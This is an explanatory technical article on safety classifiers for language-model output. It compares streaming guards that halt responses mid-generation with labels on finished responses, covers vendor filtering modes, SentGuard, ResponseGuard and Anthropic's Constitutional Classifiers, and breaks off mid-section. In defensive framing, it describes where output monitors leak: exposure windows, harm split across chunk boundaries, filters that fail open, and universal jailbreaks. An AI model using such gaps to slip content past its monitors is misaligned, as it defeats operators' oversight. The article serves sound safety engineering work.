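# Halting harmful output mid-generation versus flagging finished responses

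## What a classifier can do before and after a response is finished

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write text that their operators do not want any user to have, such as a synthesis route for a poison, working malware, or encouragement to self-harm. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such text, but the training does not always work. Many operators therefore add a safety classifier, a model (usually a much smaller one) that reads text and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Some classifiers screen the user's request, and others screen the model's response. A finished-output guard labels a response once it is complete. A streaming guard scores the response while the model is still writing it, so the operator can halt it by stopping its generation or delivery partway through.

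A classifier that monitors a response during generation can halt it before the rest is generated or reaches anyone, while one that labels finished responses can only affect what happens to text that already exists. However, the streaming classifier has to judge from partial text, and it has to do so repeatedly during every response, including harmless ones.

### How a response reaches the user

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's prompt and the tokens produced so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, write the response as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The part produced so far is the prefix. The model normally picks each token with some randomness, so the same prefix can lead to quite different endings.

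Operators can deliver a model's output all at once or as the model generates it. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* describes both modes. By default, the service generates the entire output before sending it in a single reply. With streaming switched on, it sends small pieces of text as the model produces them, so the user can start reading before the response is finished. Chat products generally stream because long answers take a long time to generate and people dislike waiting with nothing to read.

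The classifier outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that the text is harmful. The system treats the text as harmful if the score meets or exceeds a threshold. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI's moderation classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a separate score for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. The operator decides what to do with flagged text. OpenAI's accompanying guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block, partly because an appropriate refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

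### Buffer, show first, or halt

Suppose a model writes a 600-token response at 50 tokens a second. The response opens with harmless background, then at token 100, two seconds in, starts giving instructions for something dangerous. That point is the onset. The operator has three basic ways to deal with such a response, assuming for now that the classifier recognises the harm in each case.

The cautious option is to buffer the whole response, label it, and release it only if it passes, so the user receives no harmful text. But the model needs 12 seconds to write 600 tokens, so the first word appears only after 12 seconds plus the time for the check, even for users with innocent questions. The operator can instead show the text as it arrives and label it at the end. This almost eliminates the wait, but the user receives about 500 tokens of harmful text over ten seconds before the label arrives.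 Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call this interval the exposure window in *Predict, Don't React*. The operator can still remove the message from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. Developers who combine streaming with OpenAI's built-in moderation scores face the same problem, because the scores arrive only after the full output is available.

A streaming guard scores each prefix of a response during generation. If harmful text begins at token 100 and the guard halts the response at token 120, the user's exposure (the harmful text received before the halt) is about 20 tokens, or less than half a second of output. The operator also avoids generating the remaining 480 tokens.

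| Method | First text appears | Harmful tokens received | Cost when the response is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer, then label | after 12 seconds plus the check | none | the same wait |
| Show, then label | almost at once | about 500 | none that the user notices |
| Score each prefix and halt | almost at once | about 20 | some risk of a wrongful halt |

These figures depend on the length of the response. Buffering delays a 60-token answer by 1.2 seconds, so there is much less reason to use a more complex method. One compromise is to release the text in chunks, each after it passes a check.

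Halting requires extra computation. A classifier that rereads the whole prefix after every token would process 1 + 2 + … + 600 = 180,300 tokens over this 600-token response, compared with 600 for a single check at the end. Li and colleagues list this repeated encoding as one drawback of reusing ordinary classifiers mid-stream. Guards designed for streaming avoid most of it by storing intermediate results, so each new token takes only one more step.

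Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs streaming classifiers on its commercial service. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a halted stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because continuing the same conversation will bring further refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output as incomplete, although Anthropic charges for the tokens it had already streamed. Developers can also arrange for a different Claude model to take over. On a streamed request, the substitute continues from the partial text, so a wrongly interrupted user may still get an answer, but the halt cannot retract text the user has already received. If the developer did not ask for streaming, the reply omits the halted model's partial text. A halt can still be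 useful when output is buffered, because it saves the computation needed to finish a response that would be withheld.

### Why halting is the harder decision

Labelling a finished response is also difficult. In OpenAI's own tests from the classifier's release in September 2024, the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of accuracy across all thresholds, where 1 is the best possible) ranged from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. A streaming guard faces the same difficulty and has to judge from only part of the response.

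*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the technical report on an openly released streaming guard, gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the response there will cut off some chemistry students, but waiting until the harm is beyond doubt will let part of the procedure through. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes streaming guards' tendency to block sensitive but harmless text too often, and their weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safety measures), to the missing future tokens. OpenAI also warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate and that streaming may have implications for approved usage.

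Some of the difficulty comes from training. Li and colleagues point out that early tools for checking responses midway used classifiers trained on complete texts and treated each prefix as if it were the whole response. Such a classifier gets better as the response gets longer, so it tends to flag harmful output late.

Good performance on finished responses is thus weak evidence that a classifier can halt a response in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a large gap between the two abilities, though it studied degenerate responses, such as those in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, rather than harmful ones. One scorer tracked the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (roughly, how undecided the model was) over a sliding window. It ranked complete responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999 (the chance that a randomly chosen bad response scores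 higher than a randomly chosen good one). It detected all 24 degenerate responses from a model called Apertus, but its early-warning rate was only 0.042, or about one response in 24. A cruder rule, based on the cap on response length, also detected all 24, as well as all 133 degenerate responses from a Llama model, but gave no early warnings. The Apertus sample is small, and harmful instructions do not develop the way repetition does. Still, the gap is large enough to matter when a developer quotes only a finished-response score for a guard meant to interrupt.

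A finished-output guard gives one verdict after reading the whole response, including any closing passage that puts an alarming paragraph in context. If a streaming guard halts at token 120, it never sees the next sentence, even if that sentence would have shown that the "procedure" was a historical account of an accident. A guard that waits can still halt at the next token, but it cannot undo a halt. It has to choose between the two hundreds of times in a single response.

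### Repeated checks multiply false alarms

The simplest stopping rule is the first-crossing rule. Write p_t for the score that the guard gives to the prefix ending at token t, and τ for the threshold. Then:

halt at the first t for which p_t ≥ τ.

If no score reaches τ, the response runs to its end. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reverses the rule: its score measures safety, so the alarm is raised when the score first drops below the threshold. In either form, a single score can trigger the rule. When the score measures harm, the rule halts a response exactly when the highest score in it reaches τ, so one spike at token 317 is enough, however low the other 599 scores are.

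A little arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Let e be the chance that the guard fires wrongly at any one token of a safe response, and suppose for the moment that its errors at different tokens are independent. The chance of getting past one token without a false alarm is 1 − e, and the chance of getting past T tokens is (1 − e) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

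1 − (1 − e)^T.

With e = 0.0001, the guard is right about 99.99% of safe tokens, but the formula gives about a 9.5% chance of wrongly halting a safe 1,000-token response. For the 600-token response in the example above, the chance is 5.8%. An operator who will tolerate wrongful halts in only 0.1% of safe 1,000-token responses needs e to be near 0.000001, or one error in a million tokens. A long safe answer has more chances for a spike than a short one, so a threshold that works well for brief chat replies may be intolerable for someone who asks for long documents.

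The formula treats the checks as independent, so it overstates the effect for real guards. The prefixes ending at tokens 400 and 401 differ by one token and will usually get similar scores, so errors come in clusters, and further false alarms in a response do no extra damage because the first already ends it. If scores were perfectly correlated within blocks of 50 tokens and independent between blocks, a 1,000-token response would amount to 20 independent checks, and the false alarm rate at e = 0.0001 would fall from 9.5% to about 0.2%. With perfect correlation across the whole response, it would be 0.01%, the same as for a single check. Developers have to measure where their own guard falls between these extremes.

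Repeated checks can still produce many false alarms when their results are correlated. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports an example from another monitoring task, detecting when an AI system, or the AI judge that grades it, has changed its behaviour. A common practice in that task is to run a statistical test with a nominal 5% error rate on a rolling window of recent results and repeat it after every new observation. Successive windows overlap heavily, so the tests are strongly correlated, but the procedure still raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A method designed to account for the repeated tests held the rate to 3%.

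The remedy for a streaming guard is to set the threshold by counting whole responses instead of tokens. Schirmer and colleagues define the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe response triggers an alarm at any step, and they choose the threshold to keep it under a target. For a guard that scores harm, this means collecting responses known to be safe, recording the highest score each one reaches, and setting the threshold so that only a tolerable share of those peaks would cross it. Correlation between scores within a response needs no separate treatment, because each response counts only once.

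Their simplest version includes a correction for the size of the sample. With n safe responses, an observed false alarm share R and a target ε, the threshold must satisfy

R · n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

For a 5% target and 999 responses, up to 49 of them may trigger an alarm. For a 0.1% target, the operator needs at least 999 responses even if none of them triggers an alarm, because the term 1/(n + 1) alone equals 0.1% when n is 999. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and only while live traffic resembles the sample. A new model or a new group of users could invalidate it.

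Calibration of this kind limits wrongful halts, but the number of harms caught still depends on the quality of the scores. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, a classifier trained to score harm token by token caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset. Llama Guard, a classifier designed for complete text, caught below 80% on a set of adversarial conversations, where the monitor checked once per turn. The two tests differed in more than the classifier, so training is probably not the whole explanation. Operators can also make stray spikes less likely to trigger a halt by smoothing the scores, or by requiring two high scores in a row unless one is extreme, but this makes halts come somewhat later.

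Length can also distort the score from a single check. Probes are very small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that one type flagged long inputs too often.

### Counting errors, and timing them

Studies of both kinds of guard often use four measures. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard catches. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags or halts. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

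F1 depends on the share of harmful responses in the test set, so it is a poor guide to how a guard will perform in everyday use. On 10,000 responses of which half are harmful, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 4,500 and wrongly flags 250, for an F1 of 0.92. If only 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, the same guard catches 90 and wrongly flags 495, and F1 drops to 0.26. The six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues use contain between 16.7% and 57.4% unsafe responses. Ordinary traffic surely contains far less, so the false positive rate usually matters more to an operator than F1.

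A classifier that can halt a response during streaming can make timing errors that a classifier labeling finished responses cannot. It may halt the response before any harmful content has appeared, or after the user has already received some. Lenin and colleagues describe both problems, but their discussion of early halts concerns responses that would have stayed safe. If the response would later have turned harmful, people disagree about whether halting it early is an error, because the user loses some harmless text but the operator avoids any exposure.

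None of the four standard measures reflects when a guard halts a response. If three guards halt the 600-token response from earlier at token 40 (well before the onset), token 120 and token 590, the exposures are zero, about 20 tokens and about 490 tokens. Recall and F1 still count each halt as one correct catch.

Researchers have measured the timing of a halt in different ways. Kavumba and colleagues count a halt as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, late if it comes afterwards, and a miss if it never comes. This rule distinguishes a halt at token 120 from one at token 590, unless the sentence ends before token 120, but it also counts the premature halt at token 40 as on time. Schirmer and colleagues report how far through the response the alarm sounds, averaged over the harmful responses that the monitor catches. A halt at token 120 of 600 has a delay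 of 0.2 whether the harm began at token 100 or with the first word, so the figure does not measure how much harmful text got out. Computing exposure requires someone to mark where the harm begins in each test response, and two careful readers may well mark different places.

### What a finished-output label is still good for

A lot of moderation work is done when no user is waiting for a response. Lenin and colleagues built their guard because checks on complete responses come too late for live chat, but they still consider such checks suitable for auditing in batches. An auditor who wants to know how often a model produced dangerous chemistry last month doesn't need a fast classifier. The auditor has the whole text, can use a larger and slower classifier, and can rerun a better one on the same records next year. A halted response is less useful for this because the auditor can't find out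 what the model would have gone on to write.

Developers can also use finished-output labels to prepare training data, either by dropping harmful responses from a dataset or by sorting responses into harmful and safe examples. When Li and colleagues needed extra harmful examples, they had a model without safety training write responses, then labelled each one by majority vote among three classifiers that read complete text. Kavumba and colleagues trained their streaming guard on scores that an existing guard gave to completed continuations. The quality of a streaming guard can therefore depend on the finished-output guard used to prepare its training data, whose mistakes it may learn.

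OpenAI's guidance lists further uses: logging, audit trails, queues for human review, and action against accounts that repeatedly trigger flags. A false flag in a review queue takes up about a minute of a reviewer's time, while a false halt deprives a user of the answer, so an operator can set a lower threshold for review than for halting. Operators can also base account enforcement on many responses over days or weeks instead of a single borderline score. Lenin and colleagues note that an operator using a streaming guard can also let a suspicious response finish and send it to a reviewer.

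## Checking the response in chunks or sentences

An operator can run a classifier each time the model finishes another chunk of the response, instead of checking only at the end or after every token. The operator must choose how large the chunks are and whether the user sees each one before or after the classifier checks it. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA sell or publish filters that work this way, though their defaults differ. Research guards from 2026 use much smaller chunks, cut at punctuation marks.

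### The settings that three providers offer

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service by default collects the model's output in a buffer, filters it, and then either sends that chunk to the user or blocks it and returns an error. It repeats this until the response ends. Users see text arrive in bursts, which some developers dislike. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes the streaming as slow and in big chunks, and says users have reported fixing this by switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter.

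In asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream, but Microsoft guarantees only that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. English text has roughly four characters to a token, so that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft first offered this mode as a preview for approved customers, but its *Content streaming* now lists it as available to everyone. It recommends the mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, for example, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

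With asynchronous filtering, an answer can appear on the screen and then vanish. Microsoft says it is expected in this mode that users will briefly see text that the filter later flags, and it strongly recommends that developers write their own code to redact such text. To help them, the service sends the character positions that each verdict covers and the point up to which the filter has finished checking. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the model begins to recite them. The verdict that ends the stream covers characters 65 to 1,056. Such verdicts apply only to text already sent, so an application that follows Microsoft's advice would delete nearly 1,000 characters that the user has received. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims, may not cover protected material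 flagged this late.

Even in the default mode, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply then carries an error message, which the developer's application has to check for.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar pair of modes for Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. In the default synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter buffers one or more chunks and scans them before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background, and the filter blocks later chunks if the scan finds something inappropriate. AWS does not support masking (replacing a phone number with a placeholder, for example) in this mode, presumably because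 the user may already have received the number. AWS also says synchronous mode is more accurate because the filter scans every chunk before the user gets it. Scanning first reduces the user's exposure to harmful text, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful text from safe text.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding checks, called rails, to a model's input and output. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the default chunk size at 200 tokens, and each check also includes 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk. The `stream_first` setting, which is on by default, sends tokens to the user's application before the check runs on them, so developers who want to hold text back have to turn it off. NVIDIA's example configuration uses the same three values, so a developer who copies it will also show text before it is checked.

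| Setting | What the service holds back | What the user can receive before a verdict | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | each chunk, until the filter passes it | nothing, unless the filter fails | the service blocks the chunk and returns an error |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | nothing | up to about 1,000 characters past the violation | the stream stops; the developer must redact |
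| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | one or more chunks, until the scan finishes | nothing | the flagged text can be blocked or masked before the user sees it |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | nothing | whatever the model writes until the scan finishes | the filter blocks later chunks |
| NeMo Guardrails, `stream_first` on (default) | nothing | the whole chunk, plus tokens written during the check | the flagged chunk has already gone out |
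| NeMo Guardrails, `stream_first` off | each chunk, until the check | nothing | the flagged chunk can be kept from the user |

### What a 200-token chunk costs

Let v be the model's speed in tokens per second, C the chunk size in tokens and D the time one check takes in seconds. If the operator buffers each chunk, the user waits C/v + D seconds for the first text. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 4 seconds to fill. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they intervene, so the first text would appear after about 4.1 seconds. Buffering the whole 600-token response from the earlier example took 12 seconds plus the check, so chunking cuts the wait by about two thirds. Four seconds is still a long wait for the answer to a simple question, and the rest of the text arrives in two more bursts, about four seconds apart.

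If the operator shows text first, the wait almost disappears and the user's exposure depends on where in the chunk the harm begins:

exposure = tokens from the onset to the end of the chunk + v × D.

When the harmful text starts at token 100, the classifier first checks it when the chunk closes at token 200. By then the user has received about 100 harmful tokens, and receives another five during the 0.1-second check. If the harmful text had started at the beginning of a chunk, the user would have received about 205 harmful tokens. Each additional second the classifier takes adds 50 more.

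Both calculations assume that the classifier recognises the harm in the first chunk that contains any of it. If the harm starts at token 190 instead, the first chunk contains about ten harmful tokens after 190 harmless ones, and the classifier may well pass it. Even if the classifier catches the harm in the second chunk, a user behind a buffer would receive those ten tokens, because buffering ensures only that every chunk has passed the filter. A user without a buffer would also receive the next 200 tokens and the few that the model writes during the second check.

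NVIDIA's 50-token overlap helps with harm that straddles a chunk boundary. Without it, a dangerous sentence might be split across two chunks, with neither half looking bad enough to flag. With it, any passage of up to 50 tokens appears whole in at least one check. However, a procedure whose steps look harmless one at a time and become dangerous over 400 tokens still never appears whole. To catch it, the classifier has to process all the text generated so far at each check, which takes more computation.

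Smaller chunks shorten the wait. For Bedrock's agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks), AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, which the model writes in a quarter of a second. However, a 600-token response then needs about 48 checks instead of three. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, three checks would wrongly halt 3% of safe responses and 48 would halt 38%. Correlated errors would narrow that gap. Short chunks also give the classifier less context if it doesn't reread the earlier text.

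### SentGuard releases text one clause behind the model

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard meant to keep the short wait that comes with checking small pieces, without showing unchecked text. The guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. It reads the user's request and the entire response so far, then answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a short structured explanation. The verdict comes first, so the system can act on it before the explanation is complete.

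Most of the pieces that Yu and colleagues call sentences are shorter than a sentence. Their program ends a piece at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, including the Chinese equivalents, and it makes no exception for abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code. A dose of "2.5 grams" therefore splits after the "2.". The average response in their timing test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, or about 10 tokens per piece.

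The guard runs one piece behind the model. The model writes the first piece into a hidden buffer, and the guard checks it while the model writes the second. If the guard finds the first piece safe, the system shows it to the user. The guard then checks the first two pieces together while the model writes the third, and so on. If the guard flags the response, the system intervenes before the newest piece reaches the user. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 200 milliseconds to write a 10-token piece, and the guard takes 36 milliseconds on average to check it. The first words would appear after about a quarter of a second, versus more than four seconds for a buffered 200-token chunk.

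After that first piece, the guard adds a noticeable delay only if it is slower than the model. With M pieces, a guard time of D and a writing time of c for each piece, the whole response finishes later than it would without a guard by

(M − 1) × max(0, D − c) + D.

At 50 tokens a second, c is much larger than D, so the first term is zero and the only delay is the last check, which takes 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for each verdict, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a piece in about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls slightly behind and the extra delay rises to roughly 100 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues got these figures by replaying finished responses as simulated streams. On a busy service, where many conversations share the same guard, D could be much larger.

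The overlap hides the time the guard takes to run, but the operator still has to supply the computation. Checking the average response means running a 4-billion-parameter model 16 times. Without stored intermediate results, it would read 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 response tokens, against 160 for a single check at the end. The operator saves computation when the guard halts a response early. On five test sets, the guard flagged harmful responses after reading between 4.67% and 26.69% of their tokens on average, and the halts saved between 64 and 451 tokens per response.

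Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer does not remove all exposure. If the first three pieces pass and the guard detects the harm only at the fourth, the user has already received the first three.

### Training on unfinished answers

To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm. For some of these, language models wrote safe and unsafe responses to simulated harmful requests. Others came from an existing public collection. Many responses include the reasoning that some models write before their final answer.

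The guard learns when to change its verdict from labels on partial responses. For each unsafe response, an annotation marks the first sentence that gives evidence of harm. The program cuts the response at up to two points before that sentence and labels those prefixes safe. It labels the full response unsafe, along with up to three prefixes that end just after the harm appears. Each safe response contributes one early prefix and the complete text, both labelled safe. The training data therefore includes many examples of text that is still harmless but about to become harmful.

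There is good evidence that training on partial responses helps catch unsafe responses early. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete conversations caught 61.27% of unsafe responses within two pieces. Adding partial conversations raised this to 88.73%. On StreamSafe, the figure rose from 66.92% to 89.75%. Changing the underlying model made almost no difference, even between models with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. These results fit Li and colleagues' earlier observation that classifiers trained on complete text tend to react late.

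### What Det@2 and the streaming false positive rate measure

Let f be the number of the first piece at which the guard flags a response, counting from the start, with f infinite if it never does. Yu and colleagues define

Det@k = the share of unsafe responses for which f ≤ k.

Their streaming false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the guard flags at one or more prefixes. Schirmer and colleagues call this the false alarm risk.

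SentGuard caught 464 of the 517 unsafe responses in the StreamSafe test set within two pieces (a Det@2 of 89.75%) and all but one within six (a Det@6 of 99.81%). Its streaming false positive rate averaged 7.41% across StreamSafe and four public test sets, or about one safe response in 13. Many of the prompts in such test sets are provocative, so safe answers to everyday questions would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

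The detection figures may overstate the guard's performance, because Det@k counts pieces from the start of the response and not from the onset of harm. If harm begins in the fifth piece and the guard halts at the second, Det@2 records a success, although the user has lost three harmless pieces. This could be common, since SentGuard flagged 54.55% of the unsafe StreamSafe responses after a single piece, or around 10 tokens. Harmful answers may usually be recognizable from their opening words. But the guard can also see the user's request, and although its instructions tell it to judge only the response, it may have learned to flag a cooperative opening when the request is dangerous. The streaming tests also counted "uncertain" verdicts as flags, and Yu and colleagues define "uncertain" to include text whose evidence of harm is still incomplete. They annotated the first harmful sentence for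 training but do not report how far from it the halts fell.

### Are token-level decisions unstable?

Yu and colleagues justify their design partly by claiming that guards which judge every token see fragments of meaning, and so give unstable decisions and frequent false positives. Their results offer a partial test, because they compared SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from Alibaba that can score each token. They also tested Qwen3Guard-Gen, its finished-output counterpart, by running it again on each longer prefix. The streaming false positive rates were:

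| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.92% | 10.79% | 13.98% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.20% | 15.34% | 20.20% |
| XSTest | 4.62% | 3.80% | 5.16% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.49% | 4.00% | 7.93% |
| StreamSafe | about 4.8% | 12.59% | 45.39% |
| Average | 7.41% | 9.30% | 18.53% |

(SentGuard's StreamSafe figure follows from its reported average and the other four values.)

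Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged fewer safe responses than SentGuard did on WildGuardTest and on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Over the four public test sets, the two guards' false positive rates are nearly equal, averaging 8.5% and 8.1% respectively. Most of SentGuard's overall advantage comes from StreamSafe, whose test data shares sources and labelling rules with SentGuard's training data. Qwen3Guard-Stream also raised fewer false alarms on every test set than its counterpart that checks finished responses. These results don't suggest that a guard built to score tokens is especially prone to false positives.

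The comparison cannot settle the question, however, because Yu and colleagues gave every guard the response one punctuated piece at a time. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore made about as many decisions as SentGuard, whereas it would make about ten times as many if it checked every token. More decisions could well mean more wrongful halts. Showing instability would require recording the score after each token and counting how often the verdict flips between neighbouring tokens and then flips back. Yu and colleagues do not report this, so their claim of instability is plausible but untested.

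SentGuard's clearer advantage is speed. Within two pieces, it caught 88.73% of unsafe responses on WildGuardTest, compared with 52.82% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and 89.75% on StreamSafe, compared with 36.94%. Some of that speed may come from halting before the harm starts, which Det@k does not distinguish from catching harm soon after it starts.

### ResponseGuard catches most harmful answers and many harmless ones

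Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, addressed the same problem by measuring how long a single check takes. Some recent guards write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. One such guard, with 3 billion parameters, wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, which took 10.12 seconds on Na's graphics card. In that time, a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 500 tokens, so the guard could not keep up with a stream.

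Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and writes nothing. It reads the request, the response so far and any accompanying image in one pass, and compresses them into a single list of numbers. It then compares that list with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content. If z_safe and z_harm are its similarity scores for the two groups, the probability of harm is

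p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_harm − z_safe))).

A ResponseGuard check takes 67.6 milliseconds, about 1/150 of the time the reasoning guard needs, and the model writes only three or four tokens in that time. On response-harm benchmarks, ResponseGuard's average F1 was 77.31, slightly above the reasoning guard's 76.56.

In the streaming test, Na fed harmful answers to ResponseGuard one sentence at a time and stopped each answer when p first reached 0.5. The guard stopped 95.0% of the answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median halt came 7% of the way into the answer. Na attributes the early halts to harmful answers establishing their content in the first sentence or two. Unlike SentGuard, the procedure has no step for releasing approved text, so an operator who wants to keep the offending sentence off the screen would need to add a buffer.

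At the same threshold, the guard also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Na chose the setting for early interception and says that a deployed system would give up some recall for fewer false alarms. An operator needs the false positive rate to interpret the other figures, because a guard that halted every answer after its first sentence would interrupt nearly every harmful answer and withhold most of its text, but would cut off the harmless ones too. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the test rates carry over to live traffic, ResponseGuard would halt 95 harmful answers and about 2,820 harmless ones.

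Na tried one higher threshold, 0.56, at which the guard still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers and withheld 87.5% of the harmful text. A stricter setting may therefore miss few additional harmful answers, at least over this small range. But Na doesn't report how often the guard interrupted benign answers at 0.56, or its streaming recall at a low false positive rate such as 1%. An operator would need both figures to decide whether to use the guard for halting.

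ResponseGuard's scores are well calibrated on single verdicts, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. This calibration doesn't justify a threshold of 0.5 for a stream, where one high score among many checks is enough to halt a safe answer.

The lack of training on partial answers may also contribute to the high false positive rate in Na's test. Na describes no such training, and Yu and colleagues found that guards built for finished outputs also had high false positive rates when rerun on each response as it grew. WildGuard, a widely used guard of this kind, wrongly flagged 22.3% of safe responses on average. SentGuard's rate of 7.41% is much lower than WildGuard's and Na's, though Na's test used different material, so its rate is not directly comparable with SentGuard's.

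## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which score every token

SentGuard makes a decision roughly once every ten tokens. A year earlier, in January 2025, Anthropic released details of a system that makes one after every token. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it and what happened when they paid people to try to break it.

The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without scientific training would need dozens of correct answers in a row and could not tell which ones were wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step of a project succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker has a full answer and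 50% if the answer is only half-detailed. With full answers, a 50-step project succeeds about 7.7% of the time. If 40% of the answers are only half-detailed, the average step succeeds 77% of the time, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can ask again after a failure, so the numbers are only illustrative. They may still help explain why a safeguard in this field can tolerate an occasional leaked fragment more easily than one meant to block encouragement to self-harm.

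### Written rules become training data

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model starts writing. The output classifier reads the response as the model writes it, without access to the prompt.

Both classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the system should block and allow. The chemical weapons version prohibits help with buying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and allows explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry. It also lists phishing scams and Ponzi schemes as harmless, because these classifiers are meant to catch only information about chemical weapons.

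A version of Claude trained to comply with any request wrote example prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removed accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from contractors. At a fixed limit on false alarms, leaving out the examples based on the "allowed" list cut the share of attacks caught by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on little harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the limit, and more attacks get through.

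Each synthetic response has one label for the whole text, so nobody has to mark where the harmful content begins. SentGuard's training data, by contrast, needed an annotation of the first harmful sentence.

### From prefix to score

The output classifier is a language model with an added value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a score. After each token of the response, it does the following:

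1. It processes the new token, using stored results from the earlier ones, and produces a list of numbers (the hidden state) that reflects the whole prefix.
2. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds them up, along with a constant. The result is z_t.
3. A sigmoid function converts z_t into a score between 0 and 1: s_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).
4. If s_t exceeds the threshold, the system stops the stream. Otherwise the response continues.

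The score estimates how likely it is that the full response will be harmful, given only the prefix. A classifier could instead write its verdict in words, as Anthropic's input classifier does, but Lenin and colleagues point out that doing so after every response token would multiply the computation by the length of the verdict.

During training, the classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is higher when its predictions are worse. For a response of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for safe), the loss is

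L = λ · L_NTP + the sum, over t = 1 to T, of BCE(y, p_t).

Here p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −ln p_t for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p_t) for a safe one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include this loss as a regulariser, to discourage the model from fitting the labels too narrowly.

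Because the sum covers every prefix, training rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful response early. The drawback is that the harmless opening of a harmful response is also labelled "harmful", so the score mixes detection of harm already in the text with a prediction of harm to come. Kavumba and colleagues later made such prediction the explicit aim of StreamGuard.

### Five tokens, scored in two ways

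Sharma and colleagues considered two choices for p_t. The direct choice uses the latest score, so p_t = s_t. The cumulative maximum uses the highest score so far:

p_t = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_t).

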